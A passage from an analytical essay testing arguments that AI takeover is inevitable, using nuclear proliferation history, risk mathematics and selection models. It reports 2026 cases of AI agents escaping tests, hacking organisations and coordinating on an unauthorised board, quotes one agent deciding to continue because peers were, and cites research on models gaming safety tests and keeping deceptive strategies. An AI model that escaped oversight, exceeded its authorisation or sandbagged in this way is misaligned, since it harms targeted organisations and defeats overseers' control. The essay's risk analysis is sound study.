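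Fisher and Severini conclude that such questions are not open to scientific proof. That is fair for a curve that runs from the Big Bang, but too pessimistic for shorter periods. *On Inevitability* points out that in five years AI went from barely being able to write a sentence to carrying out cybercrime on its own. This is strong evidence that progress has not stalled and that AI is now improving very fast. It doesn't show how long the improvement will last, or how fast people are losing control of AI, which is the rate that an argument for takeover needs.

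Anyone could have applied the rate test to nuclear weapons in 1963. Three countries had followed the United States in just under 18 years, or about one every six years. Ten nuclear powers by 1970 would have required six more in seven years, about five times the earlier rate. Reaching 15 or 20 by 1975 would have required another one or two every year. Some acceleration was reasonable to expect, because civilian reactors were spreading and could produce plutonium. But nobody had measured how often countries that could build a bomb decided to do it, so the argument failed the test. Since 1963, six more countries have built nuclear weapons, or about one a decade.

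### The response test

The economist Ludwig von Mises observed in *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science* that historians who call an event inevitable assume that nothing powerful enough to counteract it appeared. Historians can check whether anything did, but a forecaster has to explain why any resistance will be too weak or too late.

Competition is often the best explanation. The political scientist Allan Dafoe explains how it works in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Technological determinism is, roughly, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society accordingly. Scholars mostly use the term as a criticism, since close studies of particular inventions keep finding people who made choices. Dafoe argues that determinists and their critics can both be right, depending on the scale. In a single laboratory over a few years, choices matter a great deal. Over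 generations, among many rival states and companies, those that adopt the technologies that make them richer or stronger tend to displace the others or force them to follow. Dafoe calls this mechanism "military–economic adaptationism", and it can lead to a result that none of the competitors wanted.

Japan illustrates this pressure. For more than two centuries its rulers kept most foreigners out and let the country fall behind in guns, which was safe while no stronger power threatened it. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had industrialised and built a modern army and navy. But the pressure is weak if the technology gives its owner little advantage or if rivals are far away, and competitors can sometimes agree on limits and check that everyone keeps to them.

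Nuclear weapons fit Dafoe's mechanism less well than they seem to. No state wants to face a nuclear enemy without a bomb of its own, but for many governments the advantage was doubtful. A bomb was expensive, it could frighten the neighbours into building one, and a country that built one could lose its alliance with a superpower. In *A Way of Thinking About Nuclear Proliferation*, a memorandum for the American government, Rostow (1964) argued that officials should find out which considerations mattered to each government and address those directly.

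Alliances had the clearest effect. South Korea began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s. The United States threatened to withdraw its support and pressed France to cancel the sale of a plant for extracting plutonium, and South Korea gave way. Taiwan stopped under American pressure in the 1970s and again in 1988, after one of its nuclear scientists informed the CIA. Both governments had started work and stopped under pressure from an ally, so it is hard to argue that they had never really wanted the bomb.

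The contribution of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, is harder to judge. Its members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, which gives each country some assurance about its neighbours. Sweden, which had done serious research on a bomb since the 1940s, signed in 1968. Switzerland signed the next year but kept its last planning group until 1988. Argentina and Brazil wound down their rival programmes and began inspecting each other's nuclear sites in 1991, before either had joined the treaty. The treaty did not stop Iraq, a member, from running a secret programme in the 1980s, and North Korea left in 2003. Countries that had already lost interest in the bomb found it easiest to sign, so the treaty had less effect than its long list of members suggests.

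Export controls mostly delayed the spread of nuclear weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and the main exporting countries responded by agreeing on common rules for nuclear sales. Pakistan got around these rules with centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands. Khan's network later sold the technology to Libya, which gave up its programme in 2003.

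Policy may deserve less credit than this history suggests. Heisbourg, in *How bad would the further spread of nuclear weapons be*, writes that governments never made stopping the spread an overriding aim. Mueller thinks the weapons had limited appeal. Yusuf gives some weight to both explanations. He found that countries had many incentives to abstain, including superpower guarantees. The division of credit hardly matters for the argument that the spread was inevitable, because that argument left out both the pressure on governments and their own reasons for refusing.

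It would be unfair, though, to blame someone in 1963 for not counting a treaty that didn't exist. Critics most easily misuse the response test by imagining a response that would solve the problem and treating it as if it were under way. A response should count only to the extent that somebody has begun it, has the power to carry it through and can finish in time. By that standard there was something to count in 1963, but not much. The United Nations had called in 1961 for an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and the State Department's *February 1963*, a list of that month's documents, records talks on the subject between Washington and Moscow. American alliances were also in place. In 1965 an official American panel, the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, thought that a major effort had "promise of success". None of this justified certainty that the response would either work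 or fail.

Believing an outcome is inevitable can also weaken the response to it. Fisher and Severini argue that if artificial general intelligence becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was and raced to build it first. *On Inevitability* objects that many people who work on AI safety never consider preventing superintelligence, because they take its arrival for granted. So when an argument assumes that nobody will resist, it is worth asking how many people have stopped resisting because they accepted it.

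### The path test

Causes can fully determine an outcome without making it inevitable in the sense that matters here. A marble dropped anywhere inside a bowl will end up at the bottom. If it is dropped on the ridge of a roof, a tiny difference in position will decide which side it rolls down. The same physical laws apply in both cases, but only the bowl's outcome is inevitable, because it doesn't depend on where the marble starts.

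The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem uses this contrast to define necessity in history as a matter of degree. In *Historical contingency* (1997), she proposes that an event is more necessary, and less contingent, the less sensitive it is to initial conditions. In *Nature and history* (2016), Bouterse pictures the same idea as a set of lines that start at different points. In a determined world the lines may spread apart or come together, and an outcome is inevitable if all or most of the possible lines converge on it.

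To pass the path test, an argument has to identify what pushes different histories towards the same end. With penicillin, it was natural selection. A long list of routes is not enough, because the routes may share a step. On the day Archduke Franz Ferdinand died in Sarajevo in 1914, six assassins were waiting along the streets. *The (Im)possible Ways of History* (Bakaiev, 2019) notes that even six did not make his death certain, since the plot seemed to have failed before Gavrilo Princip happened to meet him. All six also needed him to be in the city, so he would have escaped them all if he had cancelled the visit.

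The wording of an outcome can also affect whether it looks inevitable. Bakaiev points out that a war among the European powers early in the twentieth century looks much harder to avoid than one that begins on 28 July 1914. By changing the level of detail, a defender can make almost any outcome look inevitable and a critic can make it look avoidable. This is another reason to settle the exact claim before testing it.

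In 1963 the vague claim that at least one more country would get the bomb passed the path test easily. China was working hard on one, and several other countries could have built one if China had failed. The claim that there would be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975 did not pass. A country could use plutonium or enriched uranium, with or without foreign help, but every route required its government to decide to build a bomb. Kennedy's higher figures required at least 11 governments to make that decision within about a decade, each for its own reasons, with no common pressure on them all to do so.

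Routes that nobody imagined can also lead away from an outcome. *Oracles of proliferation* (Pelopidas, 2011) argues that American experts shared a picture of nuclear history, the "proliferation paradigm", that limited the changes they could imagine. Hardly anyone in 1963 would have predicted that a country would secretly build six bombs and then take them apart. *No True Scotland* (criticalmaas) argues something similar about technology in general, citing premodern societies whose inventions developed in surprisingly different directions. Those examples were chosen because they were surprising, so they show that other paths existed but not how common such paths were.

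### The early-sign test

An argument passes this test if its author names in advance what should happen before the end, and it then happens.

The more reliable a sign is, the more its absence should count against a forecast. Suppose a sign has a 90% chance of appearing if the forecast is true and a 30% chance if it is false, and the forecast starts at 50%. If the sign appears, the probability rises to 75%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 12.5%. The rise is much smaller for a sign that would probably have appeared even if the forecast were false. People misuse the test when they choose the signs afterwards, or count every alarming event as support for the forecast but never count a quiet year against it.

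Critics can misuse it too, by demanding signs of something that gives little warning or by assuming that signs they haven't seen don't exist. In August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, American intelligence still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for one, according to Yusuf.

Kennedy had made an earlier forecast that could already be checked. In a televised debate in October 1960 (excerpted in Carnegie Endowment 2003), he cited indications that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. "Capacity" may mean less than finished weapons. Still, when he gave his new forecast in March 1963, with similar numbers and later dates, most of that period had passed and no new country had tested a bomb since France in 1960.

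There were also more specific signs. Making a first bomb takes several years and some large, unusual buildings, so most of the countries that would have one by 1970 should already have been at work. A 1963 American intelligence estimate, *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, was meant to assess other countries' intentions as well as their capabilities. China was building plants to make material for bombs, Israel had a large secret reactor that American officials had discovered in 1960, and India was building a plant to separate plutonium. Sweden was doing research but had not decided to go further.

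The right three countries are easy to pick out in hindsight, but a careful observer in 1963 could have seen signs of perhaps two to four new nuclear powers within about ten years, and no sign of a dozen. The same observer would have had good reason to support Kennedy's test ban, since even three more nuclear powers meant three more governments that might use the weapons.

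## When a small repeated risk adds up to certainty

The simplest argument for an eventual AI takeover supposes that every year there is some chance people permanently lose control of a powerful AI system. If they keep running such systems, sooner or later it will happen. This argument doesn't require a theory of what machines will want. It is what A. Nobody meant by saying that "could" collapses into "will". The reasoning works for some repeated risks and fails for others, depending mainly on how the risk changes over time.

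### The perpetual safety machine

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is the argument's best-known defender. In a 2024 interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. He said developers may do a good job with the next few models, but the systems will keep learning, modifying themselves and interacting with malicious people. Because extinction, unlike credit card theft, allows no second chance, he argued that developers would have to write the most complex software ever without a single bug on the first try, and keep it bug-free for a hundred years or more.

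A perpetual motion machine is impossible because it would have to run forever without taking in energy. A machine that gets energy and repairs can run for as long as somebody supplies them. The clock in Salisbury Cathedral, which probably dates from 1386, still works because people have repaired and partly rebuilt it. Keeping AI safe by constant work would be more like maintaining the clock, and no law of physics forbids that. Yampolskiy says the people doing this work can keep up for a while but will eventually fall behind, because the gap in intelligence will become too wide and an attacker needs to find only one weakness. That may be true, but it is a forecast about how the risk will change, and the comparison with perpetual motion doesn't support it.

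Yampolskiy puts the chance that AI destroys humanity within a century at 99.99% or more. In another interview, Digital Disruption's *Roman Yampolskiy*, he says he keeps meeting people who expect doom for reasons independent of his own, and that each of them logically adds another nine to the percentage. If four reasons each independently gave a 90% chance of doom, the chance of escape would be 0.01%. But these reasons all depend on somebody building a superintelligence. If there is a 5% chance that nobody does this century, the chance of escape is at least 5%, however many reasons people think of.

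He stops short of 100% because his argument may contain a mistake, and because people may choose to build only narrow AI tools that do one job each, such as predicting how proteins fold. His estimate of 99.99% leaves a combined chance of one in 10,000 for these two possibilities, which is far too little for a new argument about a machine that nobody has built.

### How a constant risk accumulates

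If the risk of failure is *p* each year, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − *p*. The chance of getting through two years is (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*), and the chance of getting through *T* years is (1 − *p*)^*T*. The cumulative risk, which is the chance of at least one failure in *T* years, is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*

With a risk of 1% a year, the chance of lasting a century is 0.99^100, or 36.6%, so the cumulative risk is 63.4%.

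| Yearly risk | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.996% |
| 10% | 65.1% | 99.997% | Practically 100% |

However small *p* is, the chance of survival shrinks towards zero as the years go by. Yampolskiy is right about that, but reaching his figure of 99.99% within a century would take a constant risk of almost 9% a year, starting immediately. At 1% a year, it would take more than 900 years.

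Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, distinguishes cumulative risk from period risk, which is the risk in each year or century. He warns that a small change in one can require an enormous change in the other. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting another billion years, humanity would have to keep extinction risk below about two in a million per century.

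A few safe years can't show that a yearly risk is very low. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a paper on settlements in space, points out that a successful ten-year trial could not establish a 99% chance of surviving a century, which requires a yearly risk of about one in 10,000. Ten years without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only yearly risks above about 26%. Ruling out risks above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without a failure. So the absence of an AI takeover to date is very weak evidence that the long-term risk is small.

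### When the risk changes, or nobody knows it

To allow for a changing risk, we can use the hazard rate *h*(*t*), the chance of failure per unit of time at time *t*, given that no failure has happened yet. Divide the future into very short slices of length Δ*t*. The chance of getting through one slice is 1 − *h*(*t*)Δ*t*, which is almost exactly e^(−*h*(*t*)Δ*t*). Multiplying the chances for all the slices adds up the exponents, so the chance of surviving until time *T* is

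*S*(*T*) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ *h*(*t*) d*t*)

The integral is the area under a graph of the hazard rate. Failure is certain in the long run only if this area grows without limit. If the area never exceeds some total *A*, the chance of never failing is at least e^(−*A*), which is more than zero.

At a constant 1% a year, the area under the risk curve grows by 1 every century, without limit. If the rate instead starts at 1% a year and halves smoothly every decade, the area for all time is 0.01 × 10/ln 2, or about 0.144, and the cumulative risk is 1 − e^(−0.144), or about 13%. More than half of that risk comes in the first decade. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, a paper on what it would take for anything to last forever, would describe this as about 15 "years at risk", because the risk over all time equals that of about 15 years at the starting rate.

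Some hazards fall too slowly to prevent eventual failure. If the annual rate is 1% now, half that after ten years, a third after twenty, a quarter after thirty, and so on, the cumulative hazard grows without limit. Yet the chance of survival is still 79% after a century, 63% after a thousand years and 32% after a million. Failure is eventually certain, but that certainty hardly matters to anyone now alive.

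Eubanks also shows that a constant risk of total destruction, however small, eventually leads to destruction, whatever other precautions are taken. How much this matters depends on the time horizon. *What is existential security*, an essay on lasting safety, gives the example of a steady risk of one in 100 trillion a year. That risk adds up to only about 1% over a trillion years, by which time the last stars might have died.

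Nobody knows the hazard rate from AI, and this uncertainty also slows the approach to certainty. Suppose the rate is constant but unknown, and that we give each possible rate *λ* a probability from an exponential distribution, in which low rates are more likely than high ones, with a mean *μ* of 1% a year. Averaging the chance of survival over all the possible rates gives

∫₀^∞ e^(−*λT*) × (1/*μ*) e^(−*λ*/*μ*) d*λ* = 1/(1 + *μT*)

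The chance of avoiding failure for 100 years is then 50%, compared with 37% if we knew the rate was 1%. For 1,000 years it is 9%, compared with less than 0.01%. If the true rate is high, failure will probably come early, so a world that has lasted a century probably has a low rate. After 100 years without failure, our average estimate would fall from 1% to 0.5%, even if nobody had made anything safer.

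The chance of survival still approaches zero over time in this example, because every possible rate is above zero. If we add a 10% chance that the rate is zero, the cumulative risk cannot exceed 90%. Anyone who is 99.99% sure of eventual failure must therefore be almost as sure that the hazard will never die away.

### Many systems with the same weights

The same formula applies to many AI systems running at once. If 1,000 systems each have a 0.1% chance of failing this year, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues for this reason that nearly perfect alignment may not be good enough. A tiny failure rate produces many failures when people use a system millions of times, and a system that copies itself can multiply a single failure.

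Copies of an AI model are not independent, though. They have the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves, so a flaw in one copy is in all of them. If all 1,000 copies always behaved identically, they would fail together or not at all. The chance of at least one failure would drop from 63% to 0.1%, but the chance that all of them fail would rise from practically nothing to 0.1%.

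Real copies are somewhere in between, because they do different work. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the weights contain a certain flaw and, if they do, a 1% chance that a given copy's work triggers it this year. Each copy still has a 0.1% chance of failing. The chance of at least one failure among 1,000 copies is now about 10%, and if the flaw exists, about ten copies will probably fail. Running another thousand copies would hardly raise the chance of at least one failure, but training a new model with new flaws could raise it a lot.

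Shared flaws also weaken safeguards. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* considers two backup units that each fail once in ten years, on average. If repairs take a week, both units will be out of action at once about 0.00038 times a year, and cutting repairs to a day reduces this to 0.000055. But if one failure in a hundred struck both units together, that would add 0.001 a year, about 18 times the figure for one-day repairs. An AI system that checks the work of a copy of itself is a poor safeguard for the same reason.

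### Nuclear war, air travel and earthquakes

There is some chance of nuclear war every year, so by the same reasoning it must happen eventually. Snow's forecast of explosions within ten years was false, but nobody knows whether the undated prediction is false, so the nuclear case can't refute the argument about AI. The years without nuclear war do limit how high the yearly risk is likely to have been. If it had been a constant 5%, the chance of getting from 1945 to 2026 without a nuclear war would have been less than 2%. At a constant 1%, the chance would have been 44%.

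Yampolskiy rejects the comparison. He told Digital Disruption that nuclear weapons are tools people decide to use, whereas a superintelligence would be an adversary nobody could bargain with or punish. This difference matters once a superintelligence exists. Before then, the people who might build one would have to agree among themselves, and he hopes self-interest will persuade them to. He also says nuclear treaties failed, since many new countries got the bomb, but there are far fewer nuclear powers than Kennedy feared.

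A comment on the forum post *Designing for perpetual control* offers humanity as a parallel, since humanity also keeps learning without limit and could destroy itself with its own inventions. A pessimist can accept the same conclusion about humanity.

Air travel is a better test because we know what happened. From 1968 to 1977, about one in every 350,000 passenger boardings ended in death. At that rate, the roughly 4.5 billion boardings in 2019 would have led to nearly 13,000 deaths, but fewer than 300 people died. Deaths did not rise in proportion to the number of flights because engineers, pilots and regulators kept reducing the risk of each flight. An airliner still crashes in most years, so the claim that some crash will happen remains true. A defender of the argument about AI can also reply that people learn from plane crashes by investigating them, and that an AI takeover might leave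 no one able to do the same.

The argument works for earthquakes in California because the plates under the state keep moving and nobody can stop them. In 2008, American scientists estimated a more than 99% chance that California would have an earthquake of at least magnitude 6.7 within 30 years. One of magnitude 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest in 2019.

But an earthquake that is certain to happen need not become a disaster. In January 2010, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake in Haiti killed perhaps 100,000 people or more. Six weeks later, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake released about 500 times as much energy in Chile, where builders had followed strict rules for decades, and killed about 500 people. Misalignment may prove as persistent as earthquakes, but whether it leads to takeover also depends on the safeguards people build.

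### Whether a dangerous period can end

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity has about a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, with AI the largest single danger. He thinks risk this high can't last more than a few centuries, because people will either reduce it or succumb to it. If it stayed at one in six per century, the chance of avoiding such a catastrophe for a thousand years would be about 16%.

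Ord believes the dangerous period can end safely. *What is existential security* quotes his example of a risk that starts at 1% a century and falls by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, 0.81% and so on. Humanity would then have a more than 90% chance of never suffering a catastrophe. If the risk instead stayed at 1%, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. He thinks reducing the risk forever may be easier than it sounds, because good institutions and better knowledge also protect later centuries. The supply of dangerous new technologies may also run out.

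Thorstad doubts this in *High risk, low reward*. The idea that risk is high now but will soon be low is called the "time of perils" hypothesis, after a phrase of Carl Sagan's. His main target is the view that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, and he takes his opponents to assume a 20% risk per century. If the risk stays at 20%, humanity can expect only about four more centuries, so there is little future to save unless the risk drops soon and very far.

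Thorstad sees little reason to expect such a drop. If the risk is high because technology has become so powerful, more powerful technology should make it higher. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad complains that they don't explain how. He considers an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner a better argument. In it, people gain less from extra consumption as they get richer, so they spend more on safety, and the risk rises at first and then falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model doesn't treat technology as the source of risk, even though most of the danger comes from it. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although each country would rather let others pay. According to a *Summary* of the paper, he also doesn't think that settling other planets would help much against misaligned AI.

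These are good reasons not to take a safe future for granted, but they don't show that the risk will stay high. Thorstad's opponents need an enormous drop in risk to justify their claims about value, but someone who only denies that takeover is certain needs a reasonable chance that the risk will fall fast enough.

In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself could end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single system able to manage the risks. For AI takeover, this possibility may matter more than anything else he discusses. A superintelligence that reliably protected people could reduce the later risk to almost nothing, and if one took over, the loss would already have happened. Either way, most of the risk would come during the transition.

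### One critical try or many

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal. If he is right, the main danger is a single event, and its probability matters far more than how small risks add up over centuries.

Barnett and colleagues expect AI to become powerful gradually, so they think people will have many chances to get it right. They compare this to genetically engineering people to be more intelligent over many generations. The enhanced people might eventually be able to defeat everyone else, but society would have plenty of time to notice and correct problems. Yudkowsky and Soares instead compare AI to captive dragons, which will act together to kill you once they are mature, however slowly they grow up.

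Both comparisons assume what they should prove. In one, the dragons are hostile from the start and nothing their keepers learn makes any difference. In the other, the enhanced people presumably begin with ordinary human motives. The main question is how much of what developers learn from weaker systems will still apply to stronger ones.

*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* discusses another image from the book, a ladder that people climb in the dark. Each rung brings a greater reward, but the top one explodes and kills everyone. The essay objects that experience with AI so far doesn't suggest a single threshold. That is true, though people who had climbed only the lower rungs wouldn't expect to have found it yet. A commenter under the essay grants that an AI might give a warning by attempting a takeover with only a 10% chance of success, because it expected stronger rivals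 later. But the commenter thinks an AI that was almost sure to win would still put its makers in conditions they hadn't faced before.

A slower transition to superintelligence could make takeover much less likely, even if there is a threshold. One critic of MIRI's essay thought that three years of working with nearly human-level AI, before it became clearly superintelligent, would make takeover about a third as likely, though that is only one person's judgement.

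We can also combine the two views by treating each much more powerful generation of AI as a new first try. If there are 20 generations and each has a 5% chance of disaster, the total risk is 64%. If developers learn enough to cut the risk by a third with each generation, the total is about 14%.

### Failures and repairs in 2026

The hazard from AI depends on how many chances there are for something to go wrong, how often it does, and how often nobody stops it in time. If developers make each task ten times safer while people give AI ten times as many tasks, the number of failures stays the same.

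Based on a timeline of reported AI failures, Yampolskiy predicted in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) that such failures would steadily become more frequent and more serious. The events of 2026 fit this forecast well.

In July, OpenAI confirmed that models it was testing had broken out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI had described a separate case the day before, in which it paused an unreleased model that had escaped and posted to the website GitHub. On July 31, ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) reported similar trouble at Anthropic. Constantin's *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (2026) reported that the UK AI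 Security Institute and OpenAI disclosed more cases on August 5, including one agent that had faked identities to plant malware and another that had broken into a real website.

In Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI says the models that attacked Hugging Face were trying to complete tests of their hacking ability. The attack was not an attempt to take over the world. OpenAI also found that training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour, and that there had been warning signs weeks earlier. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents that coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. Großmann quotes one agent that recognised the attack was outside its instructions but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it.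 We should continue."

This is particularly worrying for anyone who relies on failures being independent, because the agents shared flaws and also influenced one another. OpenAI similarly concludes in its own report that defences must be robust and independent of one another.

The UK institute's tests provide something closer to a failure rate. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. Allowing for chance, the true rate in tests like these could be anywhere from about 5% to 14%. If each run had an independent 8% chance, the chance of at least one such action in 30 runs would be over 90%. More misbehaviour of this kind is therefore practically certain. But these were safety tests, so we can't infer the rate in ordinary use from them, and we can't tell from one round of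 testing whether the rate is rising.

Developers fix many of the failures they find, and Barnett and colleagues credit such repairs with making successive versions of OpenAI's models far more controllable. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model than those they discuss, was one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios. Better test results may not show that a model is safer, either. Großmann describes an experiment in which Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) trained models on texts about how safety tests work. The models then refused harmful requests more often on such tests, which suggests that a model can score well partly because it recognises a test.

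Some flaws also survive attempts to remove them. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), whom Großmann cites, found that deceptive strategies can persist through several kinds of further training, including training on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. A flaw that first appears in a much stronger system might be even harder to remove, because nobody would have known to look for it.

The evidence suggests that the hazard of serious incidents is rising for now. More capable agents can do more damage when they misbehave, and developers have not shown that their fixes are keeping up. A few years ago, an agent that cheated on a test could only spoil the test, but in 2026 the same behavior led agents into other companies' computers. This evidence doesn't measure the hazard of takeover, which also depends on what happens after a system misbehaves.

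### Whether one misaligned system is enough

Yampolskiy said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that nobody has made any AI system safe at its own level of ability, and that the damage from a failure is limited only by what the system can do. Fridman objected that there is a big leap from doing something unintended to destroying civilisation.

*Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* offers a useful way to calculate how reliable recovery from a recurring breakdown must be. If a breakdown happens once every ten years, and the designers will accept only a 0.01% yearly risk of serious harm from it, then recovery must fail in no more than one breakdown in 1,000. Similarly, if ten AI systems a year escape and reach outside computers, and people will accept only a 0.01% yearly risk of takeover, then no more than one escape in 100,000 must lead to takeover. At the level of AI ability in 2026, the true proportion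 may well be lower than that, but we can't establish that from the incidents, since even a hundred harmless escapes would rule out, with 95% confidence, only proportions above about 3%.

The proportion will also change as AI improves. A single misaligned system would probably be enough if it were far more capable than every person and other AI. If many systems had similar abilities, the others might help people stop a misaligned one, unless they shared its flaw or followed its lead. Copies of one model would be unreliable allies, and the Hugging Face agents persuaded themselves to continue partly because their peers were doing it. Models trained separately by different developers would provide better protection, but the systems that escaped in 2026 came from more than one company, so even separate developers can make the same kind of mistake.

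## Arguments from competition and selection

The danger from AI can fall over time only if people keep working to reduce it, and those who do may lose out to competitors. A company that tests a model for six months can lose customers to one that tests for six weeks. Four arguments start from this competitive pressure and reach different conclusions.

The essay by A. Nobody relies on the race argument, that someone will build superintelligence because no competitor can risk letting a rival build it first. The argument doesn't establish what goals the superintelligence would have, so by itself it shows only that superintelligence will exist.

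In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, expects companies and armies to keep and copy the AI systems that help them most against their rivals. He thinks these systems will tend to deceive people, gather power and avoid being switched off. He concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish and that humanity could lose control of its future.

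Forrest Landry, a philosopher of design, and Remmelt Ellen, who has popularised his work, make the strongest claim. They argue that machinery able to maintain and reproduce itself without people would slowly change until it made the Earth uninhabitable for biological life, whatever goals its makers gave it. They call this theory "substrate-needs convergence". According to *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the theory, making such machinery safe is "impossible in principle", so the only protection is never to build it.

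*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the most cautious of the four arguments. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people's work. If AI does that work instead, these institutions may stop serving people, even if no AI plots against anyone. The paper calls this a substantial risk, not a certainty.

### Whether someone will build it

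In 2025 Mechanize, the company that published Barnett and colleagues' attack on the case for doom, also released an unusually bold version of the race argument. *The future of AI is already written* argues that physical limits and economic incentives determine which technologies people develop, and that AI will automate the whole economy whatever anyone now decides. Fortune reports that Tamay Besiroglu planned to leave Epoch AI, a research institute he co-founded, to pursue this automation at Mechanize. The company has a commercial interest in its conclusion, though that doesn't make the conclusion false. Its founders also reject the case for doom, so a person can be sure that someone will build powerful AI and still not expect it to take over.

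Some good evidence supports this kind of technological determinism. Inventors tend to come up with the same things once the necessary parts exist. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone on 14 February 1876. People in the Americas, cut off from the Old World for more than ten thousand years, also invented farming, cities and writing.

But people don't use every invention they could. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys by 2018, but nobody has shown that they have cloned a person. A determinist can reply that cloning a person brings little money or power, whereas superintelligence promises a lot of both. Biological weapons are a closer comparison because they did promise power. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, and most countries never had one. But the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly expanded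 its own programme, and A. Nobody predicts this kind of cheating.

The best evidence against the race argument is how few organisations can take part. *On Inevitability* counts only two companies at the frontier and only two countries in the race, the United States and China. It says that even Europe doesn't matter to the race. An agreement to stop would therefore have to bind only two governments at first, though that number could grow as computing gets cheaper and others catch up.

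Borretti also rejects the usual claim that America and China are in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. If building superintelligence would destroy the builder too, China has as much reason as America to avoid it. A small calculation shows when this argument holds.

Suppose that being the only country to build superintelligence is worth 10 points, and that being the only one without it costs 10. If both build it, neither gains. But whoever builds it, there is a chance *p* of a disaster that costs both countries 100. If a country expects its rival to build, it should build as well, since it faces the disaster either way. If it expects its rival to hold back, building is worth

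10 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p*

and holding back is worth 0. With a 5% chance of disaster, building is worth 4.5 points, so both countries race. With a 20% chance it is worth −12, so each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. The change comes at about 9%.

Above that level, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. It has two stable outcomes, one where both sides race and one where both hold back, and which one happens depends on what each side believes about the other. The race argument is therefore much weaker if leaders come to share its proponents' fears, but stronger if each side thinks its own engineers are unusually careful. A government that puts the risk at 20% for its rival's machine but 5% for its own will still want to build first, and Borretti thinks executives at AI companies reason this way. An agreement to hold back would also need inspections that both sides trusted.

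### What selection requires

Natural selection doesn't depend on genes. Hendrycks uses three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin:

1. Variation: the members of a population differ in some trait.
2. Inheritance, which Hendrycks calls retention: later members resemble the earlier ones they come from.
3. Differences in reproduction: members with some versions of the trait leave more copies or successors than others.

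AI systems already meet all three conditions for natural selection, because companies train different models, base new ones on old ones, and drop those that customers don't like. But the conditions are very easy to meet. Hendrycks lists ten kinds of things that meet them, including languages, musical genres, legal systems and cars. Meeting them shows that some variants will spread, but not which ones or how fast.

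The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites but doesn't write out, makes this more exact:

change in the average of *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w* × Δ*z*)/*w̄*

Here *z* measures the trait, *w* is the number of successors each member leaves, and *w̄* is the average of *w*. Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance, which is positive if members with more of the trait leave more successors. Δ*z* is the difference between a member and its successors, and E is an average over the population. The first term is selection, and the second covers anything that alters the trait between generations. Developers can therefore counter a bad trait by refusing to copy the systems that have it or by retraining each new system to have less of it.

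Suppose that 1% of AI agents hide their mistakes from their users, and that this makes them look more reliable, so that companies make 5% more copies of them in each generation. The ratio of agents with the trait to agents without it then grows by 5% per generation. Now suppose that inspectors also find and delete a fraction *r* of the agents with the trait each time. The ratio is multiplied by

1.05 × (1 − *r*)

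| Share removed each generation | Share with the trait after 100 generations | After 200 generations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 99.4% |
| 3% | 5.9% | 28% |
| 10% | 0.004% | Practically none |

A slight advantage is enough to spread a rare trait to almost the whole population, but inspectors who catch and remove just one carrier in ten can nearly wipe it out. For a 5% advantage, the break-even removal rate is about 4.8%. Imperfect control can work if it is stronger than the advantage it opposes. If hiding mistakes doubled the number of copies, inspectors would have to catch more than half of the carriers every time.

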